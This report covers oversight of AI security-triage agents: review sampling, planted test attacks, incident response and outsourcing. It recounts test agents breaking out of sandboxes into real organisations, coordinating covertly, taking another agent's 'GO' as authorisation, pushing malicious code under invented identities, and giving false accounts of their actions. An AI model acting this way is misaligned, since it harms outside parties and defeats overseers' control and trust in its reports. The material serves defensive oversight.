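| Companion's verdict | Analyst closed as harmless | Analyst left uncertain | Analyst closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (38 tickets) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40 tickets) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30 tickets) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts changed the Companion's verdict on 36 tickets, making it less serious in all but two. They also deleted its recommended action from 34 reports, 24 with an uncertain verdict and 10 with a malicious one. The 38 drafts with a harmless verdict recommended no action, so the lack of deletions there is less revealing than the fact that analysts accepted all 38 verdicts.

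On 26 tickets, analysts removed the Companion's stated uncertainty before filing the report. They sometimes had good reason to be more certain than the agent. Of the 40 alerts that the Companion marked as uncertain, 15 came from the same detection rule and were closed as harmless. The rule detects Cloudflare tunnels, which make a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students at the university often set up these tunnels, but the Companion lacked this information. However, an intruder could use the same kind of tunnel, and a later investigator has no reason to look again if the report omits the original doubt. A SOC should therefore keep the agent's draft alongside the analyst's final report.

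### Whether the analysts stayed vigilant

Banstola and colleagues argue that their observations ease the concern about over-reliance. The analysts distrusted the drafts at first, changed verdicts and recommendations they disagreed with, and caught several errors. In one case the Companion invented a suspicious web address, and an analyst caught the error by asking where the address had come from. In another, an alert mentioned a known malicious file only as background, but the Companion reported the malware as if it were on the university's machine. The analyst closed that alert as harmless.

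In these cases, analysts sometimes checked carefully, but they mostly corrected the Companion on alerts it had marked as suspicious. Analysts in Bono's trial likewise scrutinised claims that something was malicious more than claims that it was safe. The researchers note that the Companion was not an official tool and that analysts used it at their own risk. They expect that trust might change if managers formally approved it.

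The study can't show how many of the 38 "harmless" verdicts were wrong, because nobody reinvestigated those alerts without seeing the Companion's draft. The analyst's verdict can't serve as the correct answer, since the draft may have influenced it. If the analyst and the Companion both missed an attack, the record would show agreement. Analysts also chose which tickets to give the Companion and may have picked those it was likely to handle well. Even if an independent investigator had confirmed all 38 verdicts, the true share of wrong ones could still have been as high as 7.6%, at 95% confidence.

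A high rate of reuse isn't evidence of accuracy either. When the researchers revised the Companion's standard instructions, they changed the layout of its reports but not how it investigated alerts. Median reuse rose from 69.8% to 94.2%. With instructions analysts wrote themselves, it was 98.2%. Analysts may have been choosing different tickets by then, but they were more willing to file a report that looked like their own.

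Making evidence easy to verify also increased use. At first, the Companion described the results of its lookups in words, and analysts used it on only three tickets in more than four weeks. The researchers then had it attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted. Analysts kept at least some of these screenshots in 90% of later reports, and in the last four weeks they used the Companion on 47.9% of the SOC's tickets.

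Banstola and colleagues conclude that verifiability is the key to adoption. A screenshot from the source rules out one important error, since the language model can't invent the image, but it doesn't show that the agent searched in the right place or that the result supports its verdict. For instance, a screenshot of the malicious file's entry would have been genuine, even though the file had nothing to do with the university's machine. A reviewer who checks only the evidence in the report will also miss the searches the agent never ran.

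The three main users estimated that the Companion saved them 30% to 50% of their time on a ticket. This estimate is rough because the study has no measured times for similar tickets without the Companion. The study also doesn't show how much of the saving came from less searching and how much, if any, from less checking.

### Fading skill

Analysts can catch an agent's errors only if they can still do the investigation themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI fell by about 6% after three months of using AI support. This is one study from medicine, and research on the subject is at an early stage. But a participant in Thurner and colleagues' study feared a similar loss of skill in SOCs, and compared it to people losing the ability to read a paper map.

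Junior analysts may be at greater risk because they start with less skill. Thurner and colleagues note that many of their participants considered language models most useful for junior staff, yet some said that only experts can reliably spot the models' errors. Many analysts also learn the job by doing triage. If an agent takes over the routine alerts, a new analyst may never see enough harmless activity to recognise what is unusual.

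The university's SOC managed part of this risk by giving the Companion only to analysts with at least six months' experience. But by the end of the study, one of the Companion's main users said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." Other SOCs could start new analysts without an agent and give every analyst some cases to work unaided each week. The review procedure below can supply those cases.

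### A review procedure

The procedure has four parts:

1. Each week, a program picks closed alerts at random. An analyst who didn't handle them investigates each one again from the original logs, without seeing the agent's verdict or report.
2. A penetration-testing team plants test attacks in the live systems, and the SOC counts how many the agent closes.
3. For alerts that always need a person's decision, the analyst records a verdict before the software shows the agent's.
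4. The rota includes fixed hours for review, which managers don't take away when the queue is long.

In the random review, reviewers can infer the agent's hidden verdict if they know that it closed every alert in the sample. The program should therefore mix in some alerts that the agent escalated, including real attacks, after removing anything that reveals their outcome. This gives reviewers a reason to expect attacks. It also shows how many attacks they miss, which the SOC needs to know to interpret a review that finds none.

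Planted attacks should use the same routes as real ones and leave ordinary traces in the logs, with no label the agent could recognise. Someone on duty has to know about them so that a test doesn't set off a real shutdown. If the agent passes an attack to an analyst, the SOC can also see whether the analyst reaches the right verdict. Tests before deployment estimate the agent's miss rate on known attacks, and planted attacks show whether that rate holds in daily work.

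Analysts should over-rely on the agent less if they record their own verdict before seeing its answer, according to research that Liu and Gao cite. But the medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* also gave their own estimate first, and they still sometimes switched to a wrong one. The software should therefore keep both answers and ask the analyst which piece of evidence changed their mind. This takes up much of the time the agent would have saved, so it suits alerts about critical servers and administrators better than routine ones.

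### What a clean result proves

Suppose reviewers find no errors in 3,000 randomly chosen closures. If a share *p* of all closures is wrong, the chance that *n* random ones include no error is:

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

With *p* at 0.1% and *n* at 3,000, that chance is about 5%. A higher error rate would make a clean result even less likely, so the SOC can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of its closures are wrong. The same formula applies to planted attacks, with *p* as the miss rate:

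| Result | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 300 closures, no errors | 1% of closures wrong |
| 3,000 closures, no errors | 0.1% of closures wrong |
| 3,000 closures, one error | 0.16% of closures wrong |
| 60 planted attacks, all caught | 5% of attacks missed |
| 60 planted attacks, one missed | 8% of attacks missed |
| 300 planted attacks, all caught | 1% of attacks missed |

An agent that closes every alert unread can meet an error limit of 0.1%. If one alert in 10,000 is a real attack, a random sample of 3,000 alerts would contain no real attacks 74% of the time, and the agent would pass the review. Planting 60 attacks among the alerts would expose the agent immediately, because it would miss all of them.

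Random review works much better where attacks are common. In the earlier example, 120 of the 1,000 emails reported each week were malicious. If an agent closes 880 of the emails and misses a fifth of the malicious ones, 24 of the closed emails are malicious. A weekly random sample of 88 closed emails would have about a 91% chance of including at least one of them. A SOC can therefore rely mainly on random review for reported emails, but for most other alerts it needs planted attacks as well.

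The limits in the table hold only if every closure has the same chance of selection, including those from nights and weekends. The errors must also be independent. If one false lesson in the agent's memory causes a hundred wrong closures on a single day, a sample from other days will miss them all. As with any measured miss rate, the agent must also stay the same throughout.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every wrong closure. If they miss 17%, as Bono's unaided analysts did, finding no wrong closures in a sample of 3,000 supports a limit no lower than 0.12%. If they see the agent's verdict and miss 46%, the limit rises to almost 0.19%. A SOC can replace these miss rates with its own by measuring how many of the mixed-in attacks its reviewers miss.

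The main assumption is that the planted attacks resemble the ones the SOC will face. If the team divides the 60 equally among five types and the agent catches them all, the miss rate for any one type could still be as high as 22%. The team should plant more of the types that would do the most damage. Attackers will also try methods that nobody thought to test, and planting more attacks can't set an upper limit on the miss rate for those.

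### Making time for review

Reviewing a sample of 3,000 closures would take 120 hours at 2.4 minutes each, the time Bono's unaided analysts spent on a harmless email. Other alerts can take much longer. At 10 minutes each, the review would take 500 hours, or almost 10 hours a week for a year, and the SOC will probably have changed the agent by then. A smaller SOC could review 300 closures after each major change, which would take 50 hours at 10 minutes each, and put more of its effort into planted attacks. Sixty attacks over three months is about five a week.

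If the SOC doesn't reserve these hours, analysts will probably fit the review between other tasks, under the time pressure that Thurner and colleagues' participants blamed for over-reliance. Short sessions also make sense because Anthropic's testers quickly became less careful. Managers shouldn't judge reviewers by how many alerts they review. An outside provider that does the review itself may have an incentive to keep these hours low, so the client should choose at least some of the samples.

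When a reviewer finds an alert that the agent wrongly closed, the SOC should treat it as a possible intrusion and find out what the attacker has done since. It should also search for other closed alerts of the same type, from the same source or with the same explanation, because the agent may have repeated the mistake. Until the team knows the cause, the agent should pass all alerts of that type to an analyst. After the fix, reviewers should start a new sample and not count earlier reviews towards it.

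## Detecting and stopping a corrupted or overreaching agent

When reviewers find that an agent closed an alert about a real attack, the agent may simply have judged badly. But someone may also have altered it or stolen its credentials, which would make its other recent verdicts suspect too. The agent may also have begun doing things outside its job. If an agent is compromised or overreaching, the SOC has to stop it, work out what it did and cover its work in the meantime.

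### How an agent becomes corrupted

An intruder's simplest route is to steal the agent's credentials, the secret keys or tokens that identify it to other software. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that these are easy to steal if an organisation never changes them, shares them between agents or stores them badly. The intruder can then close alerts in the agent's name. An intruder can also change the agent's instructions or save a false lesson in its memory, as in the web server example.

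Attackers can poison an agent's tools too. The joint guidance describes attackers who publish a malicious tool under a name similar to a legitimate tool's. It also warns about tools that load new packages while running, since a tool the SOC has approved can then change without new approval.

An attacker can poison the model itself by planting false examples in its training data, for instance to make it treat one kind of malware as harmless. A SOC usually can't inspect a vendor's model for this and has to rely on tests. Other agents that trust the corrupted agent's output can spread its errors without being corrupted themselves.

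### How an unaltered agent overreaches

According to the joint guidance, an agent may exceed its task even without an attacker. It may find a shortcut that meets the wording of a goal but defeats its purpose, or combine tools in a sequence that nobody foresaw. It may also pursue a goal to an extreme or misread a vague request. An agent told to "gather all relevant evidence", for example, has no clear point at which to stop.

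One hypothetical case in the guidance shows how hard it can be to tell these failures apart. A company gives an agent broad write access to install security patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch to every device and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent does both because its permissions allow it to delete the logs, even though the insider isn't in the IT group that may order the deletion.

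The guidance lists this case under behaviour risks, but the insider manipulated the agent into deleting the logs. The agent would have overreached if it had deleted them on its own to free disk space for the patch, and it would be corrupted if an intruder had added the deletion to its standing instructions. The system log could show the same entry in all three cases, so a SOC should stop the agent before establishing the cause.

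The agent's own explanation is weak evidence of that cause. The guidance warns that some AI systems have given false information about their actions, for example to avoid being shut down, and that agents may behave differently during evaluation. A SOC can check the agent's account against records made by other software without having to decide whether the agent is capable of deceit.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

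The best-documented case of overreach happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the test asked agents to exploit software flaws, and the company had switched off its usual cyber safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they exchanged messages and reached the internet through a shared service for installing software. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

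METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to spend six days at OpenAI for its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. The investigators delegated much of the reading of some 1,300 very long transcripts to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and the investigation did not cover the company's remedies.

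OpenAI's report says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR's concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring software worked. Either way, the agents were trying to pass the test. Many of them had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

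Some agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that declined to take part and one that paused because its task did not cover real systems. Another agent then posted "GO", and the paused agent took this as authorisation and continued. A company that runs several agents therefore needs to give approval through a channel that no agent can write to.

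### Two more tests that reached real systems

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models were supposed to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network. Their instructions set no limits on where to look and said they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm had left the connection open.

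The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and continued. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had noted that this would be an attack if the internet were real, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. A newer research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a training failure. That is a fair description of the open connection, but less so of Opus 4.7's decision to continue.

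The UK's AI Security Institute had its own incident a few days after OpenAI's disclosure. In 10 of its 122 tests, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* that the tests covered seven models, with internet access on and misuse filters off.

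The most serious action was an attempt to get malicious code into a real open-source project. According to *Cyber roundup* (2026), a news article from the accountancy body ICAEW, agents invented online identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer noticed. The institute's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes, dates the activity to 25–28 July and says that the attempts failed and that the institute knows of no real-world harm. The institute contained the incident about an hour after discovering it.

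### What carries over to a company's own agents

None of these tests gives a rate that a SOC could apply to its own agent. Anthropic's six runs are about one in 23,500 and the institute's ten are about one in 12, but Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, mostly in tests meant to be offline, while the institute also counted failed attempts and allowed internet access. All three organisations gave the agents offensive tasks and removed safeguards that customers normally get.

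Those safeguards probably help a lot. OpenAI repeated its test with the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT, and found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could drop more than 100-fold. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what its models did. However, both companies are judging their own products after the event, and another firm's agent may lack the same protections.

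A penetration-testing agent works under the conditions closest to those of these tests, because it also attacks systems and may run with fewer filters. Its owner should block every address outside the agreed targets, then try to connect to confirm that the block works. Anthropic's instructions described a restriction that did not exist, and neither Anthropic nor its testing partner had noticed.

Triage agents have less dangerous tasks, but they can also get one they can't complete. If a log source stops working and the agent still has to reach a verdict, it may look for evidence in places it shouldn't access. The SOC can make this less likely by accepting "not enough evidence" as a valid result and passing those alerts to an analyst. OpenAI is now training its models to report broken tasks or stop safely.

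These agents broke into real organisations, but the agents belonged to AI developers. The payroll searches that Patel describes at an unnamed financial firm are still the closest example from a working SOC, and that account can't be checked. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reasonably concludes that the first two disclosures don't establish an industry pattern but do show that the risk is no longer hypothetical.

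### How OpenAI's warnings went unheeded

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) makes this its headline, and the company's own timeline supports it:

| Date in 2026 | Sign of trouble | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board |
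| 27 June | An alert showed a scan of the internal network | On-call staff traced it to the test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | The shared service had failed, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board | OpenAI did not notice until 19 July |
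| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | An alert showed unusual use of the service's accounts | Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 |

On 27 June, the staff seem to have been reassured when they found an explanation for the alert. They knew which test had caused the scan, but a test that scans the company's own network is still a problem. A SOC could make the same mistake by closing an alert about strange searches just because its own agent made them.

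The July repair fixed the flaw that responders had found but left the cause in place. The agents still had very hard tasks and a shared service, and they found another way out within about a day of the restart. Before switching an agent back on, a SOC should know why the agent left its task and which permission it used.

The delay on 19 July also did harm. In the five and a half hours between the alert and the first shutdowns, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's cloud storage. Agents based on a different model had also found key material left over from the earlier break-in and used it to make themselves administrators again.

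For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also defining who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. A SOC can adopt both rules without new software.

### Detecting the problem

Detection depends on records that the agent cannot edit. The SIEM should record each search the agent runs, the EDR console should record each isolation, and the approval service should record each request. All three should send copies to storage where the agent's account has no write access, as the joint guidance recommends. METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale, while OpenAI says tampering did not affect the logs its monitors see. The records should also show whether a person approved each action, which Patel says many organisations don't log. An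 alarm should sound if any of the three systems stops sending records.

The SOC can then compare what the agent did with what it was asked to do. Each investigation would start with a short list of the machines, accounts and data sources that the alert concerns. For a phishing email, this might be the recipient's mailbox, the sign-in records and the laptop. If the agent searches the payroll system, which isn't on the list, a program flags the search. The list may need to grow during an investigation, for example when the attacker has moved to a second machine. The program can add that machine if the logs show a connection to the first one, and otherwise ask an analyst.

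An agent's attempts to use new destinations or privileges should trigger the most urgent alerts. A triage agent uses much the same addresses and permissions every day, so even a blocked attempt to use a new one is worth investigating. So is any attempt to change logs, detection rules or the agent's own access. The SOC can set the approval service to block the agent's changes automatically and page someone when any of these events occurs. The guidance calls for automatic restrictions like these. An unusual search can wait for review the same day.

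Stolen credentials need a different check, since the thief may do only what the agent normally does. Every alert that the agent's account closes should match a recorded investigation by the model. A closure without one suggests that somebody used the credentials directly. A program can catch altered instructions or tools by comparing them with the approved versions before each run. Memory changes legitimately, so the SOC needs a record of who approved each lesson. A model poisoned before approval would still match its approved version, so planted attacks are the main way to find it.

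OpenAI relies heavily on another method, in which a second model reads an agent's reasoning and actions and reports anything suspicious. OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. That estimate is optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitor with knowledge of the incident. Many companies that buy an agent can't see its reasoning, but they can still monitor its actions.

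### Stopping the agent and undoing the damage

The order of the response matters, because some steps can destroy what others need:

1. Block the agent's changes and stop its current work.
2. Revoke its keys, tokens and open sessions.
3. Copy its memory, instructions, tools and records before altering them.
4. Work out the earliest date on which the problem could have begun.
5. Reverse the changes it has made since then, and replace every secret it could read.
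6. Re-examine every verdict since that date.
7. Rebuild the agent from a clean copy, test it and return its permissions in stages.

Responders have to stop the program and also replace every key the agent could read, including its own, because a stolen key still works after the program stops. They also have to look for copies of keys in shared storage, where OpenAI's agents found theirs.

The team should keep enough evidence to reproduce the failure. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to have access to the models, full transcripts or environments, and interviews with staff. A SOC that rents its model should therefore record the exact version and ask the vendor to keep it available. If the team deletes a false lesson before copying it, nobody may be able to prove later why the agent closed an alert.

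The problem usually starts before the alarm. Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April, but the company didn't find them until late July. The two affected organisations it had reached by then hadn't noticed anything. A SOC should date the problem from the last time it knows the agent was sound, such as its last successful comparison with the approved versions. If it has no such date, it should go back to the day the agent started work.

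### An invented case, hour by hour

An insurance company receives 240 alerts a day. Its agent closes 200 and passes 40 to analysts. One Thursday night, its monitoring system raises an alarm.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 02:00 | The agent's account closes two alerts from an unknown address, with no matching investigation. The approval service blocks the account's changes and pages the on-call analyst and the agent's owner. |
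| 02:20 | The analyst can't explain the closures. She stops the agent and revokes its keys and sessions. Urgent alerts now go straight to her phone, and a fixed playbook still isolates laptops that run known ransomware. |
| 03:00 | The owner copies the agent's memory, instructions, tools and records. He finds a lesson that remote logins through one supplier's network are harmless. A colleague's account saved it nine days ago, while she was on holiday. |
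| 03:30 | They disable the colleague's account and read the 14 closed alerts that cite the lesson. Three of them show an intruder logging in to a file server. |
| 04:00 | The on-call manager approves disconnecting the server. The analyst saves its logs and running programs for the investigation. |
| 05:00 | The owner reopens the 16 alerts and removes the lesson. He also reverses a change to a detection rule that the intruder made with the agent's key. |
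| 06:00 | Engineers replace every password and key that the agent or the colleague could read. |
| 08:00 | The day shift arrives. Two analysts take over the intrusion, and three analysts and two IT staff take over the agent's alerts. |
| 12:00 | A clean copy of the agent, with an empty memory and read-only access, begins to re-examine the old verdicts. |
| 17:00 | The owner reports what the team knows and keeps the agent off for the night. A second analyst joins the on-call rota. |

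The analyst stopped the agent at 02:20 although she had no proof of an intrusion. Even if the stop had turned out to be unnecessary, it would have added little work. The agent closes about eight alerts an hour, so at 10 minutes per alert, analysts would have needed about four hours to handle the alerts from a three-hour stop.

Covering a whole day is harder. At 10 minutes each, 240 alerts take 40 hours. Five people working seven and a half hours each can handle 225, so the 15 least urgent alerts wait. This works only because the two IT staff stay in practice by doing a triage shift without the agent every month. A company without such people should decide beforehand which alerts can wait and for how long.

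Over nine days the agent gave 2,160 verdicts, 1,800 of them closures. Analysts would need 360 hours to redo them all. The clean copy can do a first pass for about $240 if it costs 11 cents per alert, as AIDA did. This pass includes the 360 alerts that the agent passed on to analysts, because its reports may have misled them. If the copy disagrees with 5% of the old verdicts, analysts then read those 108 alerts and a random 100 of the others, which takes about 35 hours. If the evidence pointed to the model instead of the lesson and the key, the team would need a different model for the first pass, because the clean copy would run on the same poisoned model.

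The response would begin the same way if an overreaching agent had set off the alarm, for example by starting to read payroll data. The team would still replace the keys, because the agent might have copied them somewhere. But the team wouldn't find a false lesson to delete or an intruder to remove, and an agent restored from a clean copy would do the same thing again. The team would have to remove the agent's access to payroll data and rewrite the vague task that led the agent to read it.

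In either case, the agent should return to work gradually. The owner approves each old lesson again before restoring it. The agent then repeats its tests, including the one with planted hostile records, and spends some days recording verdicts without closing anything. Someone other than the owner should approve its return to normal duty, since the owner may be eager to show that the problem is over. The joint guidance also advises organisations to test their response to a compromised agent in advance. Switching the agent off for one ordinary shift every few months would test whether revocation works and whether the people on the cover list can still do the job.

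## Keeping responsibility when the work is outsourced

The insurance company could stop its agent at 02:20 because its own analyst controlled the agent's keys. Many organisations instead pay a managed security provider, an outside firm that runs some or all of a client's security monitoring and response. If the provider's agent wrongly closes an alert, the client may never see the alert, the searches the agent ran or the false lesson that misled the agent.

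### Why buyers check so little

A client can't see how hard its provider works, so a provider on a fixed fee can save money by investigating less, and the client will probably not notice. Economists call this moral hazard.

Serious breaches are too rare for a client to tell a careless provider from a careful one by whether a breach has happened. Suppose the chance of a serious breach each year is 2% with a careless provider and 1% with a careful one. The chance of getting through five years without one is then about 90% with the careless provider and 95% with the careful one, so a client that has had no serious breach in five years still has little evidence about which kind of provider it has.

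When a breach happens, the provider may not be to blame. *Bilateral Liability-Based Contracts in Information Security Outsourcing* (Hui, Ke and colleagues, 2019) describes the 2013 attack on the retailer Target, which lost more than 100 million customer records at a cost of $148 million. Target's security vendor, FireEye, had apparently detected the attack and warned Target, which did nothing. In other cases the cause may be a server the client never patched or a log it switched off, and each side can blame the other.

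The provider usually writes its own performance report and can choose measures that make it look good, such as the number of alerts handled. One early customer had a second firm watch his provider for this reason. If a provider were doing something wrong, "would they tell you? Probably not," he said in eWeek's *Managed Security Deals Leave Networks Vulnerable*.

Refunds for poor service are often too small to change this. Hui, Ke and colleagues list contract terms from eight large providers. For several services, Dell SecureWorks refunded one-thirtieth of the monthly charge, and only if the client had met conditions such as keeping its security devices connected. CenturyLink refunded two days' charges, and BT at most half a month's. IBM offered more generous terms for its premium service, paying a sum agreed in advance. These contracts are years old and current terms may differ, but a buyer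 can easily check its own.

Suppose a client pays £15,000 a month, and extra checks costing the provider £40,000 a year would cut the yearly chance of a £2 million breach from 5% to 2%. The checks would save the client an average of £60,000 a year, so they are worth doing. But if the provider owes only a day's fee after a breach, the checks would save it an average of just £15 a year, or £450 if it had to refund a full month's fee. A missed attack could also damage the provider's reputation, but only if somebody finds out about it.

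### Whether one firm should both prevent and detect breaches

A larger penalty can make a provider less willing to look for breaches. If the same firm blocks attacks and searches for those that got through, each breach it finds is evidence of its own failure. *Outsourcing Information Security* (Cezar, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2014) shows in a theoretical analysis that giving both jobs to one provider, then the usual practice, significantly discourages it from detecting breaches.

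The client can hire a second firm for detection, which has no failures of its own to hide. Cezar, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan find that this helps with detection but can leave the client worse off overall. Prevention and detection work better when one firm does both. For example, the firm that manages the firewall knows which connections are new, but a separate firm watching for intruders may not. The split also creates new conflicts between the client's interests and those of the two providers.

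They propose a third contract that they find superior in several respects. G5 Cybersecurity's *Want Better Security?* (2010), a short news summary of research on such contracts, describes one that penalises the provider for a breach but rewards it for being the one to reveal it. A simple calculation shows how large the difference has to be. A provider that has found a breach gains by reporting it if:

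*penalty after reporting it < chance that someone else finds it × penalty if someone else does.*

If the penalty for a breach is £200,000 and there is a 50% chance that someone else finds it, the provider should pay less than £100,000 if it reports the breach itself. That amount must be even lower to cover the cost of searching for breaches. But if the provider profits from reporting a breach, it has less reason to prevent one.

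Clients can neglect their part too, since a client that expects full compensation has less reason to patch its servers. Lee, Geng and Raghunathan (2013), in *Contracting Information Security in the Presence of Double Moral Hazard*, show that the standard refund contract can't solve this two-sided problem. Hui, Ke and colleagues suggest paying compensation only if the client's own effort exceeded an agreed threshold. In their model, this leads both sides to make the best possible effort if someone can verify the client's effort after a breach. It also handles verification errors better than compensation that rises with the client's effort.

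These mathematical models predate AI agents, and none measures how real providers behave. Their practical lesson is to write down what each side must do and keep evidence of whether it did. A client's duties might include patching critical flaws within two weeks and answering urgent calls within 15 minutes.

### What changes when the provider uses agents

Agents already do much of this work. Aaron Bugal of Sophos, which sells managed detection and response, told PCQuest that the company serves more than 60,000 customers and that autonomous functions review, resolve and close more than half of its cases. He said several systems assess the evidence and unfamiliar cases may go to a senior analyst. This is the vendor's own account, and the share of cases closed doesn't show how many were real attacks.

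Some familiar measures, such as response time, no longer show how much effort a provider makes. When people did all the work, a provider needed enough analysts to look at every alert within 15 minutes. An agent can meet the same target by closing each alert after one poor search. A fixed fee also rewards closing alerts, because an alert costs the provider pence if the agent closes it and several pounds if an analyst has to read it. The client may also be glad to receive fewer alerts.

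The provider can also replace the model behind the service overnight without changing the product name or report format. A client might notice new analysts by their voices on the phone, but it may not notice a new model. Its most recent test results would then apply to an agent it no longer uses.

Errors can spread across clients that share a security provider. Hui, Hui and Yue (2012) study the risk of sharing a provider in *Information Security Outsourcing with System Interdependency and Mandatory Security Requirement* and find that a mandatory security requirement makes the provider work harder but also encourages it to serve more clients. If those clients also share an agent, an attacker who finds text that manipulates the agent at one company can try the same text at the others.

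Agents can leave a much better record of their work than analysts can. A provider can store every search and result, and a client can have the agent investigate old alerts again. This could reduce the moral hazard, but only if the client has a right to the records and somebody to read them.

### When a specialist still does better

Handing the work to a specialist may still be the safer choice for a small organisation. Schneier's *The Case for Outsourcing Security* compares outsourcing with healthcare, where people want immediate access to experts in an emergency but don't want someone else to make life-and-death decisions for them. Two analysts working 37.5 hours a week can cover less than half of the week's 168 hours, even if their shifts never overlap and they take no holidays. A provider can staff the night shift for many clients at once, and it sees attacks on one client before they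 reach another.

In-house teams are hard to judge as well. One buyer told Network Computing that he kept security in-house because he couldn't audit outside providers effectively. The magazine replied by asking how companies measure their own teams. An organisation that has never tested its analysts has no basis for assuming they do better than a provider.

By a rough comparison, a provider does better than a small team that would leave most of its alerts unread. If the team reads a fifth of its alerts and catches 90% of the attacks among them, it catches 18% of all attacks that raise an alert. A provider's agent that reads every alert might catch only 60% of the attacks, but that is still more than the team catches. If the team can read every alert, its 90% is clearly better.

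The advantage depends on four conditions:

- The provider receives the logs it needs, including those from the client's most important systems.
- It knows what is normal for the client. The agent in the university SOC marked students' network tunnels as uncertain because it lacked such knowledge.
- Someone at the client can act on a warning at any hour, which Target failed to do.
- The client has measured the provider's miss rate on its own systems and would change provider if the results were bad.

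A small organisation can meet these conditions with one capable employee and an on-call rota. If nobody there understands the provider's warnings, the organisation can't use or check the service it has bought.

### Who answers for a failure

Using several agents can make it hard to trace the cause of a failure. In a hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, one agent plans a task, another retrieves information and a third carries out payments. When a payment goes wrong, the logs are too fragmented to show which agent or design choice caused the error. Agents can also create other agents that their operators don't see. In a managed service, the agents may belong to the provider, the model to a second company and the lookup tools to a third, with each company holding part of the record.

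The joint guidance tells organisations to define in their policies who is legally accountable and who owns the risk, and to assign responsibility for errors clearly. It also recommends keeping a single audit log of exchanges between agents and having agents state where the key parts of their answers came from. The guidance is not legally binding. TechRadar's *Trust and judgement*, an opinion article by an executive at the security software company Splunk, notes that an AI system can't answer to a board or regulator, so the chief information security officer usually has to.

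The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which applies to banks, insurers and other financial firms, is more specific. Under Article 28, in the official text on EUR-Lex, a firm remains "fully responsible" for its legal obligations when it buys technology services. Before signing, the firm has to assess the provider, including any conflicts of interest. Under Article 29, it also has to consider whether a long chain of subcontractors would prevent it from monitoring the work. These articles don't mention AI, but the concern about subcontractors applies naturally to a provider that rents its model from another company.

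A telecoms company that sold SOC monitoring and incident handling questioned whether a financial client could still demand DORA's contract terms, since the company was already subject to NIS2, the EU's general cyber security directive. EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, answered in *3501* (2026) that the provider's status under NIS2 makes no difference. The financial firm can't delegate its obligations, and other contracts can't limit its right to audit the provider.

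NIS2 covers organisations in many other sectors, which it classes as "essential" or "important". Under Article 20 (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2022), their management bodies must approve security measures and oversee how they are carried out. Managers must also take training, and member states must make it possible to hold them liable for breaches of Article 21, which includes duties to handle incidents, secure relations with suppliers and assess whether the measures work. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) adds that authorities can temporarily suspend an essential entity's chief executive if the entity fails to comply with enforcement measures.

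One missed attack doesn't by itself break these rules, because Article 21 requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures, not perfect ones. But managers who accepted a provider's summaries for years without ever asking for a test would struggle to show that they had overseen its work.

Clients also depend on their provider to meet the reporting deadlines in NIS2. An organisation has to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and usually a final report a month later. If the provider takes two days to pass on what it knows, the authorities may decide that the 24 hours began before the client was told.

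The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 that apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including AI agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. They take effect a year later. The draft guidelines set out expectations for oversight by boards and senior managers, according to Fintech News Singapore. They also covered human oversight, testing and AI supplied by third parties, according to Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026). Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes a separate framework for agents that carry out financial tasks, which MAS and industry partners published in July.

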